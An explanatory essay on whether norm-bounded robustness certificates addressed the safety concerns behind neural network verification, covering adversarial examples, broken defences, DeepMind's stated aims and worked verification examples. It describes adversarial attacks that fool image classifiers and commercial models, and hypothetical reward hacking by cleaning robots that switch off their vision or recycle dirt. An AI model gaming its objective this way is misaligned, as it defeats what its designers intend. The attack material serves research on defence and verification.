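# Did norm-bounded robustness certificates address the safety concerns behind neural network verification?

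## Adversarial examples, norm balls and certificates

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically how a neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs, instead of trying inputs one at a time. From about 2017, researchers at DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Stanford and elsewhere put much of their effort into one kind of proof about image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into classes. The proof, called a robustness certificate, establishes that the predicted class stays the same when someone alters a picture by less than a fixed small amount. Many of these researchers offered such certificates as a step towards safe AI. How far the certificates advanced that goal depends on exactly what they guarantee.

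### What a classifier does and how it fails

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a grey-scale image, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network passes these numbers through layers of multiplication and addition, using weights set during training, and produces one score per class. The prediction for an image x, written F(x), is the class with the highest score. Most of the experiments use one of three public collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

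Around 2013 such networks began to match people on several of these benchmarks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network could recognise a picture but misclassify a nearly identical one, contrary to what it had seemed natural to assume. They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. The exact search is too hard to carry out, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. This worked for every image and network they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one randomly chosen set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

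Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues could bring a network's accuracy to zero with changes whose typical size was about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise some sixteen times as strong made the digits almost unreadable to a person, and yet the network still got about half of them right. So the dangerous inputs are rare, and a tester who samples at random will probably miss them, while someone who searches for them finds them easily. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks with different training data, so an attacker does not necessarily need access to the network under attack. (Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier in the same year, as Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out.)

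DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) illustrates adversarial examples with two versions of a sloth photograph that look the same to a person. The classifier labels one a three-toed sloth and the other a race car, both with more than 99% confidence. No pixel differs by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

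Szegedy's group called such inputs adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) applied the term to images from the dataset with small, worst-case changes. By 2018 Goodfellow, who says he coined the term, preferred to define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err, even if it doesn't resemble a normal input. He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, for which a leading vision model offered only the tag "material". The broader definition is more useful here because it leaves open how many adversarial examples are small changes, and the certificates cover only small changes.

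### Measuring the size of a change

A proof about small changes needs a definition of "small". Researchers define it with a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into a single number. For an image of four pixels, the list might be 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0.

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.04.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
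- The l0 norm is the number of pixels that changed at all, here 2.

These rules can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 under l-infinity, 2.8 under l2 and 784 under l0. Flipping a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 under all three. The brightening is therefore the smaller change under l-infinity but the larger one under l2 and l0.

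Carlini and Wagner (2016) used all three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but acknowledged that none matches human perception exactly. Goodfellow illustrates the problem with l2 using MNIST. He found a 4 and a 9 that lie only 2.83 apart, whereas a 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel lies 4.8 from the clean original, so a different digit is closer under l2 than a noisy copy of the same one. Under l-infinity the noisy copy is closer, at 0.3, while the nearest pair of different digits in his comparison is 0.76 apart. Much of the work on certificates therefore uses l-infinity.

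Once there is a norm, the rest follows quickly. The norm ball around an image x is the set of all images within a distance ε of it, and ε is the perturbation budget. Under l-infinity the "ball" is really a box, since each pixel may move up or down by as much as ε whatever the other pixels do. A classifier F is locally robust at x if its prediction is the same everywhere in the ball:

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\quad F(x')=F(x).$$

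Local robustness concerns only the inputs close to one image, so a classifier can be robust at one photograph of a sloth and fragile at another.

Researchers had a practical reason for choosing this set. They needed the right answer for each altered image to score a classifier, and paying people to label every image an attack produces is slow and expensive. If the allowed change is small enough, the altered image still shows what the original showed, so the original label carries over. Goodfellow acknowledged that this made the norm ball a convenient game for basic research, and that it was never a model of real attackers.

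### Why testing did not settle the matter

The obvious way to check local robustness is to attack the classifier. A typical attack starts somewhere in the ball and uses the gradient to find how to change each pixel to raise the network's error fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back into the ball if necessary, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. If the predicted class changes, the classifier is not robust at that image. If it doesn't change, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have missed an adversarial example. Checking every image in the ball is infeasible. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit could take only three values (down by ε, unchanged, up by ε), the ball would contain about 10<sup>374</sup> images.

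This worry mattered in practice because the attacks repeatedly turned out to be weak. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains one network and then trains a second on the first one's graded outputs instead of hard labels. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks against it, and each succeeded on every image.

Two years later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them seemed strong because they disrupted the gradient that attacks rely on, but the adversarial examples still existed. Some, for instance, put the image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient. Because this step returns almost the same image, the researchers could run it normally and treat it as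 doing nothing when computing the gradient. With this and two related techniques, the researchers defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

Researchers learned to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defence. By 2020 nearly all papers proposing new defences included such tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then attacked thirteen recent defences from the top conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, using only well-known techniques. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of the failure rate across the field, but it does show that competent researchers following the recommended practice could still be wrong about their own systems.

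Adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the network to classify the results correctly, held up when Athalye and colleagues tested it. One such network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a budget of 0.031. But the evidence for it is that nobody has yet found a better attack, which was also the evidence for the defences that failed. A defender has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has tried. The underlying weakness also persists in newer models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used attack methods about a decade old to make commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, respond to slightly altered pictures as if they showed something else.

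### Certificates

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) proposed to end this arms race by proof. A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier is locally robust at a given image with a given budget. Broadly, a verifier (the program that looks for the proof) computes a limit on how high any wrong class's score can rise, relative to the right one's, anywhere in the ball. If the limit shows that no wrong class can score higher than the right one, no attack within the ball can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

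A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and without soundness there is no guarantee. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property it is asked about. Completeness takes a lot of computation, and Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that complete methods have trouble with networks of modern size. Many practical verifiers are therefore sound but incomplete, including the one Kohli and colleagues describe. When such a verifier fails to find a proof, the classifier may be fragile at that image, or it may be robust and the computed limit too loose to show it.

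The usual summary figure is verified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier also finds a certificate. With n test images x<sub>i</sub>, correct labels y<sub>i</sub>, and C(x<sub>i</sub>) = 1 whenever the verifier succeeds, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[F(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } C(x_i)=1\big],$$

where the symbol 𝟙 counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

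Verification gives a lower bound on the share of images that a classifier gets both right and robust, and testing with attacks gives an upper bound. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 images right. A verifier certifies 60 of those, an attack finds adversarial examples for 20, and neither succeeds on the remaining 15. Verified accuracy is 60%, and accuracy under attack is 75%, because the attack failed on 75 of the correctly classified images. The true share lies between these figures, and better verifiers raise the lower one while better attacks reduce the upper one.

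The early figures were modest. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST that misclassified 4.2% of clean test images. Their certificates guaranteed that no attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 could raise the error above 35%, a verified accuracy of 65%. For roughly 31% of the images, the network gave the right answer but the method could not rule out an attack. Still, the 35% bound would hold against any cleverer attack within that budget, a guarantee that none of the broken defences had offered.

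### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose a carmaker certifies the network that recognises road signs. We can then ask whether the network has the certified property, whether that property is the one that matters on the road, and whether having it makes the car safe. People can easily mistake a yes to the first question for a yes to all three, partly because of words like "certified" and "guaranteed".

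Verification deals with whether the model has the stated property, and a sound proof settles that for the images and the budget in question.

A verifier cannot determine whether the property it checks matters. Local robustness requires only that the prediction stay constant, even if it is wrong. A classifier that called every sign a stop sign would pass the check at every image and with any budget. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Position*, along with a less obvious one: an image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then shows that the attacker's label is stable. Verified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but it requires labels, which are available for test images but not for the signs that a car passes. The ball may also leave out relevant changes, since a sticker on the sign or an odd angle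 may put the image far outside it.

The classifier is only one of the car's many components. Mangal and colleagues, who defend certification, describe the link between a robust model and a safe system as relatively unexplored. They argue that robustness in the norm ball is a minimal requirement for using models where security is critical, and they cite early work in which better perception models allowed stronger safety proofs for the systems around them. Cullen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that a certificate against small changes to the input doesn't stop an attacker from tampering with the training data or stealing the model. They also worry that the people who run the system may trust the certificate and leave out other protections.

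## How DeepMind and others justified verification as safety work

Whether certificates were a good use of effort depends on what people wanted from them. The researchers described their aims fairly fully in research agendas, blog posts, an interview and the introductions to their papers. These texts are good evidence of purpose but weaker evidence of priorities, because researchers also use a paper's opening paragraph to persuade readers that the work matters.

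### The case for proof before DeepMind's work

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) made an early case for verification as safety research in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on the article. The three wanted strong guarantees that increasingly autonomous cars, trading systems and weapons would behave as intended. They cited seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware), as an encouraging precedent. Its developers had checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

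Russell and colleagues separated verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A theorem about a verified agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such an agent can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of the second problem is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. No proof will catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

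A robustness certificate has the same form. Here φ is the assumption that the input lies within ε of a particular image, and ψ is the requirement that the label stay the same. Both ways of going wrong had therefore been described in print about two years before most of the work on certificates began. Russell and colleagues also considered future systems that modify or improve themselves many times in succession. They expected existing tools to be hard to apply to such systems, partly because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from being used in the obvious way to show that a similar system is reliable.

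Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were concerned with accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They supported work on security but set it aside as a separate subject, and none of their five problems needs an attacker. They illustrated all five with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (a side effect).
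- It might switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective and defeats the purpose).
- It might throw out someone's phone because its owners cannot check every decision.
- It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket while exploring.
- It might carry habits from the office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

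The factory floor is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Amodei and colleagues were especially worried about bad decisions that are silent and unpredictable. They expected all these problems to grow as systems learned by trial and error, worked in more complex environments and directly controlled things like industrial machinery, where a person may have no chance to correct a mistake.

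Computer scientists who already worked on proofs about hardware and software saw different obstacles. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2016, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) pointed out that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove, all of which are hard to get for a self-driving car. Engineers may be unable even to list the features of the environment that matter in rush-hour traffic. If, as a precaution, they allow for every conceivable behaviour of other road users, the verifier reports so many spurious failures that its output is useless. It is also unclear how to write a specification for a module that tells people from other objects.

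Seshia and colleagues suggested getting round this last problem by specifying the whole car. The requirement that it keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state and doesn't mention the recognition module. For the module itself, they thought a "likely" specification, inferred from its behaviour, might be enough. Work on norm balls instead specified the component. Local robustness was attractive because it is easy to write down, but it has no direct connection to how close the car gets to a pedestrian. Interest in modelling the environment continued. Russell, Tegmark and Seshia later helped to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposed combining a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the world with a safety specification and a verifier.

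The argument closest to the work on certificates came from computer security. In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot argued in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that the limits of testing make proof necessary when there is an attacker. They thought testing was sufficient for naturally occurring inputs in traditional applications.

Goodfellow and Papernot also acknowledged the limits of norm balls. Nobody can list in advance all the natural images around which a classifier should be stable, so a proof about the images in a test set does not cover most of the inputs the classifier will receive. Small balls are also a conservative choice, because the region that should have the same label is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that is hard to describe. They concluded that researchers would first have to define the full set of inputs that a model should get right,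 and they took seriously the possibility that no model would ever be fully robust and accurate on that set.

### DeepMind's division of AI safety

DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog in September 2018 (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). The first post, by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues, sorted technical safety problems into specification (defining what the system is for), robustness (keeping it within safe limits when something disturbs it) and assurance (being able to monitor and control it while it runs).

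The researchers then distinguished three kinds of specification, which DeepMind also called the wish, the design and the behaviour. As MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* summarises them, the ideal specification is what a system's creators have in mind, the design specification is the objective they actually optimise, and the revealed specification is how the system performs. With Russell's vacuum cleaner, the wish is a clean floor, the design rewards dirt collected, and the behaviour is an endless cycle of dumping and collecting, which fits the design perfectly but does not fulfil the wish. Rob Alexander of the University of York remarked on a system-safety mailing list that such gaps also occur outside machine learning, and even outside software. Alexander (2018) wrote in *AI and safety* that machine learning just provides new ways to produce them.

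In DeepMind's scheme, a norm-ball certificate belongs mainly under robustness, since it concerns how a system responds to a disturbed input. It adds little to assurance in DeepMind's sense because it doesn't help anyone monitor or stop a system in use, though a proof before release is reassuring in the ordinary sense. Whether the certified property captures what the designers want is a question of specification.

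### The March 2019 post

Six months later, Kohli and three colleagues in DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group made the company's fullest public case for verification. They presented it as a continuation of software engineering. Programmers have spent decades building tools against bugs, from tests of single components to formal proofs, while people who train neural networks mostly check them on a separate set of data. That check measures average performance, and the group also wanted acceptable performance in the worst case.

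DeepMind researchers defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, by which they meant its intended functionality. They later defined a specification mathematically, as a relationship that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs. Under the first, broader definition, a network without bugs does what people want, but under the mathematical one it only has to satisfy a formula, which people may have picked because it was convenient. Much of the programme's appeal comes from the broad definition, but a verifier can only work with the mathematical one.

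The post's examples of specifications go well beyond small changes to images. Kohli and colleagues mention safety constraints that rule out catastrophic failures, predictions that are consistent with the laws of physics, and fairness. They divide the work into testing, training and proof. Testing searches deliberately for the inputs on which a system does worst. Training computes a limit on the worst possible violation and teaches the network to keep that limit low. Proof guarantees that the system meets the specification, which testing cannot do.

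The safety argument itself appears in the group's discussion of testing and concerns autonomous agents. A single mistake by such an agent may have large consequences, so even a very small probability of failure is unacceptable. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions a day and one in ten million is disastrous. It will cause a disaster about every ten days, yet a tester who tries 10,000 random situations has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. For agents, the group proposed a more efficient search for failures. They said the search should also catch failures that arise naturally, for instance because an agent has not learned to cope with unfamiliar situations.

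The post's most compelling reason concerns agents, and it directly supports a better form of testing. The proofs that Kohli and colleagues illustrate in detail concern a classifier of handwritten digits. They expected proofs to extend to other kinds of models and properties, and cited work by Chongli Qin, another member of the group, as a start. But the argument about serious mistakes justifies certificates for small perturbations only if the methods also work on the systems that make those mistakes.

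In their outlook, Kohli and colleagues wrote that small perturbations, typically of images, had provided "an excellent testbed" for developing methods of testing, training and verification. They said they had begun to explore properties "directly relevant in the real world", which suggests they did not count small perturbations among them. They also warned that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. As agents became more intelligent and acted in less structured surroundings, developers would need systems that could start from a partial specification and learn the rest from people's feedback. Kohli and colleagues also wanted AI to help design tests and proofs as systems grew too complex for people to do it unaided, and publicly available tools that would show ordinary engineers how a model might fail.

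The group treated norm balls as a testbed, so it would be unfair to criticise the group for believing they were enough. But a testbed's value depends on what people later manage to do outside it.

### Kohli's account of the purpose

In June 2019 Pushmeet Kohli, who led the group, discussed its work on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social benefit (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*). He described the team's aims much as the post had: to stress-test systems, to train them to meet society's expectations, and to prove mathematically, rather than show statistically, that they did. He said that testers ordinarily ask a network a few questions, a method that works for people because the examiner already knows roughly how people think. Testers can't assume they know this about a network, so his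 team tried to cover a whole space of questions at once.

When Robert Wiblin asked what AI could learn from software safety, Kohli warned against leaving a known defect in place on the assumption that nobody will find it. "Nature will find your bug or the adversary will find your bug", he said, with harmful consequences in both cases. His argument is broader than the security argument of Goodfellow and Papernot, who had thought testing adequate for natural inputs. Kohli did not pursue one difficulty this raises. A proof aimed at an adversary protects against natural changes only if they stay inside the set of inputs the proof covers, and natural changes are not limited to a perturbation budget.

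Wiblin also asked about DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, which studied artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could in principle take on any task. Kohli called it a sister team that worked closely with his and shared techniques with it. His team worked on problems that already existed, while the AGI team worked on extremely hard ones that he expected within a few years. Asked whether the two kinds of work would merge as systems became more powerful, he replied, "One would hope so," because the basic problems were quite similar. The one difference he named was that people can get by with a limited language for saying what they want in a narrow domain, but it is unclear what language would be adequate for a system that can do anything.

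Similar problems may still need different solutions. Certificates could help with general systems only if someone stated the right properties for open-ended tasks and built verifiers that could handle much larger models. Kohli did not claim that anyone had done either, and he thought deciding what to verify was the harder part. Much of the grander framing on the page is Wiblin's. He told listeners that DeepMind's systems could one day have more influence over the future than humans, while Kohli tended to talk about operating systems, aeroplanes and cars.

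Kohli also gave a reason for the work that has little to do with advanced AI. He compared safety, which some people think slows progress, to a seatbelt on a drive around the world, which hardly matters over one kilometre but strongly affects who arrives over the whole distance. By that standard, a certificate that only made ordinary classifiers more dependable would be a success. He also cautioned that solving a data set is not the same as solving the problem it represents. This caution applies to verified accuracy too, since researchers measure it on the same few data sets.

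Chongli Qin also gave a talk on the subject to an effective altruism audience. Many people in that movement worry about the long-term risks of AI, so the group had listeners who were concerned about much more than misclassified photographs.

### The reasons in the technical papers

The technical papers justified verification more narrowly. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, began with adversarial attacks, against which nobody had a complete defence. They also argued that testing on held-out data, which assumes that inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, is insufficient in domains with "critical safety constraints". Such domains, they wrote, may require a stronger test, for example that the network withstand adversarial perturbations within certain bounds.

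With that "for example", the paper moves from safety-critical domains to bounded perturbations without arguing that such perturbations are what makes those domains dangerous. The method was more general than this example. Dvijotham and colleagues showed how to state other properties in the same framework, such as monotonicity, which requires that the output never fall when an input rises. This property might be useful in a network that predicts a car's braking distance from its speed.

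In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) motivated their work almost entirely by the arms race between attacks and defences. They opened with a network that seemed robust on a picture of an eight. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, could not change the network's answer within a perturbation budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found an altered picture within the same budget that the network classified as a two. This is a strong reason to prefer proof to testing once someone has chosen the property to verify, but in their introduction they did not name any application in which the error would be dangerous.

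Two years later the safety language was more prominent. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues started from the need for networks in safety-critical domains to behave as expected "under all circumstances". They wrote that specifications can come from safety constraints (a robot should never enter certain states), from prior knowledge such as the laws of physics, or from the requirement that small changes to an input have small effects. Their experiments covered only the last kind. They verified classifiers of digits and small colour images against l-infinity perturbations, and verified that a digit-generating network stays accurate when its internal code for an image changes slightly.

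Dathathri and colleagues made a more modest case for the work in the paper's broader impact section. They acknowledged that the method could not yet handle state-of-the-art models, and saw its value in smaller networks that run safety-critical systems, such as learned controllers on embedded computers (small, dedicated computers inside other machines). They also noted that the method would not correct biases in the training data, and that someone could use it to verify a model built to do harm. The claim about smaller networks is easier to defend than one about all circumstances, and easier to check, because one can look for controllers that people have verified.

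The public texts therefore gave much more space to accidents, natural failures and future agents, while the papers gave more to attackers and benchmark scores. Genre explains some of this difference. A paper needs a problem with measurable results, which norm balls provide, while a blog post can describe a whole research programme. Several of the same people wrote both within about a year, and the post calls the benchmark problem a testbed, so there is little reason to suspect bad faith. But someone who read only the public texts could easily expect more from a certificate than the papers aimed to provide. The emphasis also kept changing. The abstract of Dvijotham's 2021 Los Alamos National Laboratory talk, *Neural Network Verification*, says the main reason for formal guarantees is that a network may work in an environment significantly different from the one in which it learned. This is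 distribution shift, as in the factory-floor accident, and a ball of small pixel changes around familiar images captures very little of it.

Funding may also offer a weak clue to the work's purpose. The US National Science Foundation supported the work of Dathathri and colleagues, and one of them, Aditi Raghunathan, held fellowships from Google and from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds research on the risks of advanced AI. Because a fellowship supports a person rather than a particular project, hers is only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy saw certificates as a way to reduce those risks, or that it shared the reasons in the paper's introduction.

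### Five concerns

Five concerns recur in these texts. Nobody promised to resolve all five, so it is fair to judge the certificates by how much progress they made on each.

1. Rare failures where mistakes are costly. Kohli and colleagues stated this most directly. To help, a proof has to cover the situations that a system will actually face, which are far more numerous than the images in a test set.

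2. Malicious inputs. This was the main motive in the papers of 2018 and the whole of the case that Goodfellow and Papernot made for proof. A certificate helps to the extent that real attackers have to stay within its perturbation budget.

3. Natural changes in inputs. Light, weather and unfamiliar surroundings all alter what a system sees, and nobody chooses the alteration to be small. Certificates could help directly, if the proven set includes such changes, or indirectly, if networks trained to withstand small perturbations also turn out to cope better with natural ones. The indirect benefit is a matter for experiment.

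4. Incomplete or wrong specifications. Russell and colleagues had explained why no proof can establish that a requirement is the right one. Verification research could still contribute by making more of what people want expressible in a form that a verifier can check, or by exposing a bad requirement before anyone relies on it.

5. More capable agents in open environments. Here the object of proof would be a long series of actions whose effects depend on a world that the designers only partly understand, and the agent might go on learning after the proof was complete. An image classifier gives one answer to one picture and stops, so this concern lies furthest from the testbed.

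## What a certificate proves and what it leaves open

A verifier cannot check every image in the norm ball, so it searches for the worst case and usually computes only a conservative estimate of it.

### Verification as a search

Dvijotham and colleagues treat verification as a search for the largest violation of a property. For robustness, the violation is the score of some other class minus the score of the class that the network predicts for the original image. The search covers every altered image x′ in the ball around x:

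$$V=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(s_{\text{other}}(x')-s_{\text{predicted}}(x')\big).$$

If V is negative, the other class's score always stays below the correct class's score, so the property holds. For an MNIST digit, a verifier has to check this nine times, once for each other digit.

Finding V exactly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and few computer scientists expect to find one. But a verifier only needs a number that V cannot exceed, because if that number is negative, V must be negative too.

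Dvijotham and colleagues also used the same approach to bound how far an attacker could shift the sum of two predicted MNIST digits by altering both images within a shared budget. In another experiment, they bounded how often a model that predicts activity in software projects could switch its prediction if someone altered its inputs by up to 3%.

### A network small enough to check by hand

An example network has two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and two classes, A and B. It first computes z<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 0.5. It then applies ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The results, h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(z<sub>1</sub>) and h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(z<sub>2</sub>), are the scores of A and B.

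For the input (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so the network predicts B with a margin of 0.3. With a perturbation budget of 0.1 under l-infinity, x<sub>1</sub> can range from 0.5 to 0.7 and x<sub>2</sub> from 0.3 to 0.5. The largest violation V is the maximum of h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub> over this box.

This network is simple enough to solve exactly. Neither z<sub>1</sub> nor z<sub>2</sub> is negative anywhere in the box, so ReLU changes nothing and

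$$h_1-h_2=(x_1-x_2)-(x_1+x_2-0.5)=0.5-2x_2.$$

The first input cancels out. The worst case is x<sub>2</sub> = 0.3, which gives V = −0.1, so the network is robust at this input. A and B first tie at x<sub>2</sub> = 0.25, so the exact radius within which the prediction holds is 0.15. In a realistic network, nobody can see such cancellations by inspection. One of the models that Gowal and colleagues trained on small images had 230,000 hidden units, and different combinations of them switch on and off across the ball.

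### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of any way to bound V. It replaces every number in the network with a range, which Gowal and colleagues describe by its centre and radius. A layer of multiplications and additions treats the centres as ordinary inputs, but it multiplies the radii by the absolute values of the weights because the worst case can come from either direction.

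In the example, both inputs have a radius of 0.1. The centre of z<sub>1</sub> is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and its radius is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so z<sub>1</sub> lies between 0 and 0.4. Similarly, z<sub>2</sub> lies between 0.3 and 0.7. ReLU leaves both ranges unchanged. The worst combination is h<sub>1</sub> = 0.4 with h<sub>2</sub> = 0.3, which gives a bound of +0.1. Because this bound is positive, it does not prove that the network is robust, even though it is.

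The bound is loose because no single input produces this combination. h<sub>1</sub> reaches 0.4 only when x<sub>1</sub> is 0.7, but h<sub>2</sub> falls to 0.3 only when x<sub>1</sub> is 0.5. Interval bounds don't capture how both hidden units depend on the same x<sub>1</sub>. In this example they can prove robustness only for budgets below 0.075, half the exact radius, and in a deep network they can become looser with each layer.

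Computing intervals takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so they can be used during training. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of the usual loss on the clean image and a loss based on the worst scores the intervals allow, with the right class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top. They slowly raised the perturbation budget from zero. Training made the intervals fairly tight, and the results beat those of more sophisticated methods. On a network trained in the ordinary way, the same intervals are often too loose to be useful, so a high verified accuracy partly reflects how well the network suits the verification method.

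### The Lagrangian dual

Dvijotham and colleagues found a way to keep some of the connection between hidden units and inputs. They start by cutting it. In the example, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> become free variables that can take any value in their intervals, whatever the inputs are. They then add a term to the objective for each equation that may now fail:

$$\text{ReLU}(z_1)-\text{ReLU}(z_2)+a\,(x_1-x_2-z_1)+b\,(x_1+x_2-0.5-z_2).$$

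The numbers a and b are called Lagrange multipliers. (Dvijotham and colleagues write the brackets the other way round, which reverses the signs of the multipliers.)

When z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> have the values that the network would compute, both brackets are zero and the expression equals the true violation. The search now includes all these cases along with many impossible ones, so its maximum is at least V for any a and b, though a bad choice makes the bound loose.

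Cutting the connection also makes the problem easy, because each variable now appears in its own part, which the verifier can maximise independently. A part with a ReLU reaches its maximum at one end of its interval or at zero, so the verifier has to try at most three values.

| Part to maximise | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 1, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z<sub>1</sub>) − a·z<sub>1</sub>, for z<sub>1</sub> from 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
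| −ReLU(z<sub>2</sub>) − b·z<sub>2</sub>, for z<sub>2</sub> from 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| a(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + b(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 0.5), over the box | 0 | −0.1 |
| Bound on V | +0.1 | −0.1 |

With both multipliers at zero, the equations have no effect and the result is the interval bound. With multipliers of 1 and −1, x<sub>1</sub> cancels out of the last part, as it did in the hand calculation. The bound is then −0.1, which proves that the network is robust. Multipliers of −1 and 1 give a bound of +0.7, which is valid but too loose to prove robustness.

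A verifier can start with any multipliers and adjust them step by step to lower the bound. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. The verifier can also stop at any time with a valid bound. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) uses a second neural network to propose the multipliers. Nobody has to trust that network, because bad multipliers can only weaken the bound. Deeper networks need further multipliers for the equations that link each ReLU's output to its input. Kohli and colleagues describe the effect of these multipliers geometrically, as extra constraints that refine the boxes from interval propagation.

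The method is still incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. If the budget in the example rises to 0.14, z<sub>1</sub> can be slightly negative, so its interval includes the point where ReLU bends. The best possible multipliers then give a bound of +0.02, although the exact answer is −0.02. In this example the method works up to a budget of about 0.133. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, their best bound equals that of an existing linear relaxation, which replaces each bent ReLU with a region bounded by straight lines. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that a family of methods that relax the network layer by layer share this limit. The DeepMind researchers could predict how tight a bound would be only for special cases, such as networks with one hidden layer and smooth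 activation functions, and acknowledged that these results don't immediately apply to most practical situations.

### What semidefinite relaxations add

A verifier can get past this limit by tracking hidden units jointly. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) starts from the fact that h = ReLU(z) exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The method introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of actual products is. This preserves some of the relations between units. In the example with a budget of 0.14, it gives a bound of about −0.004, which is just enough for a proof.

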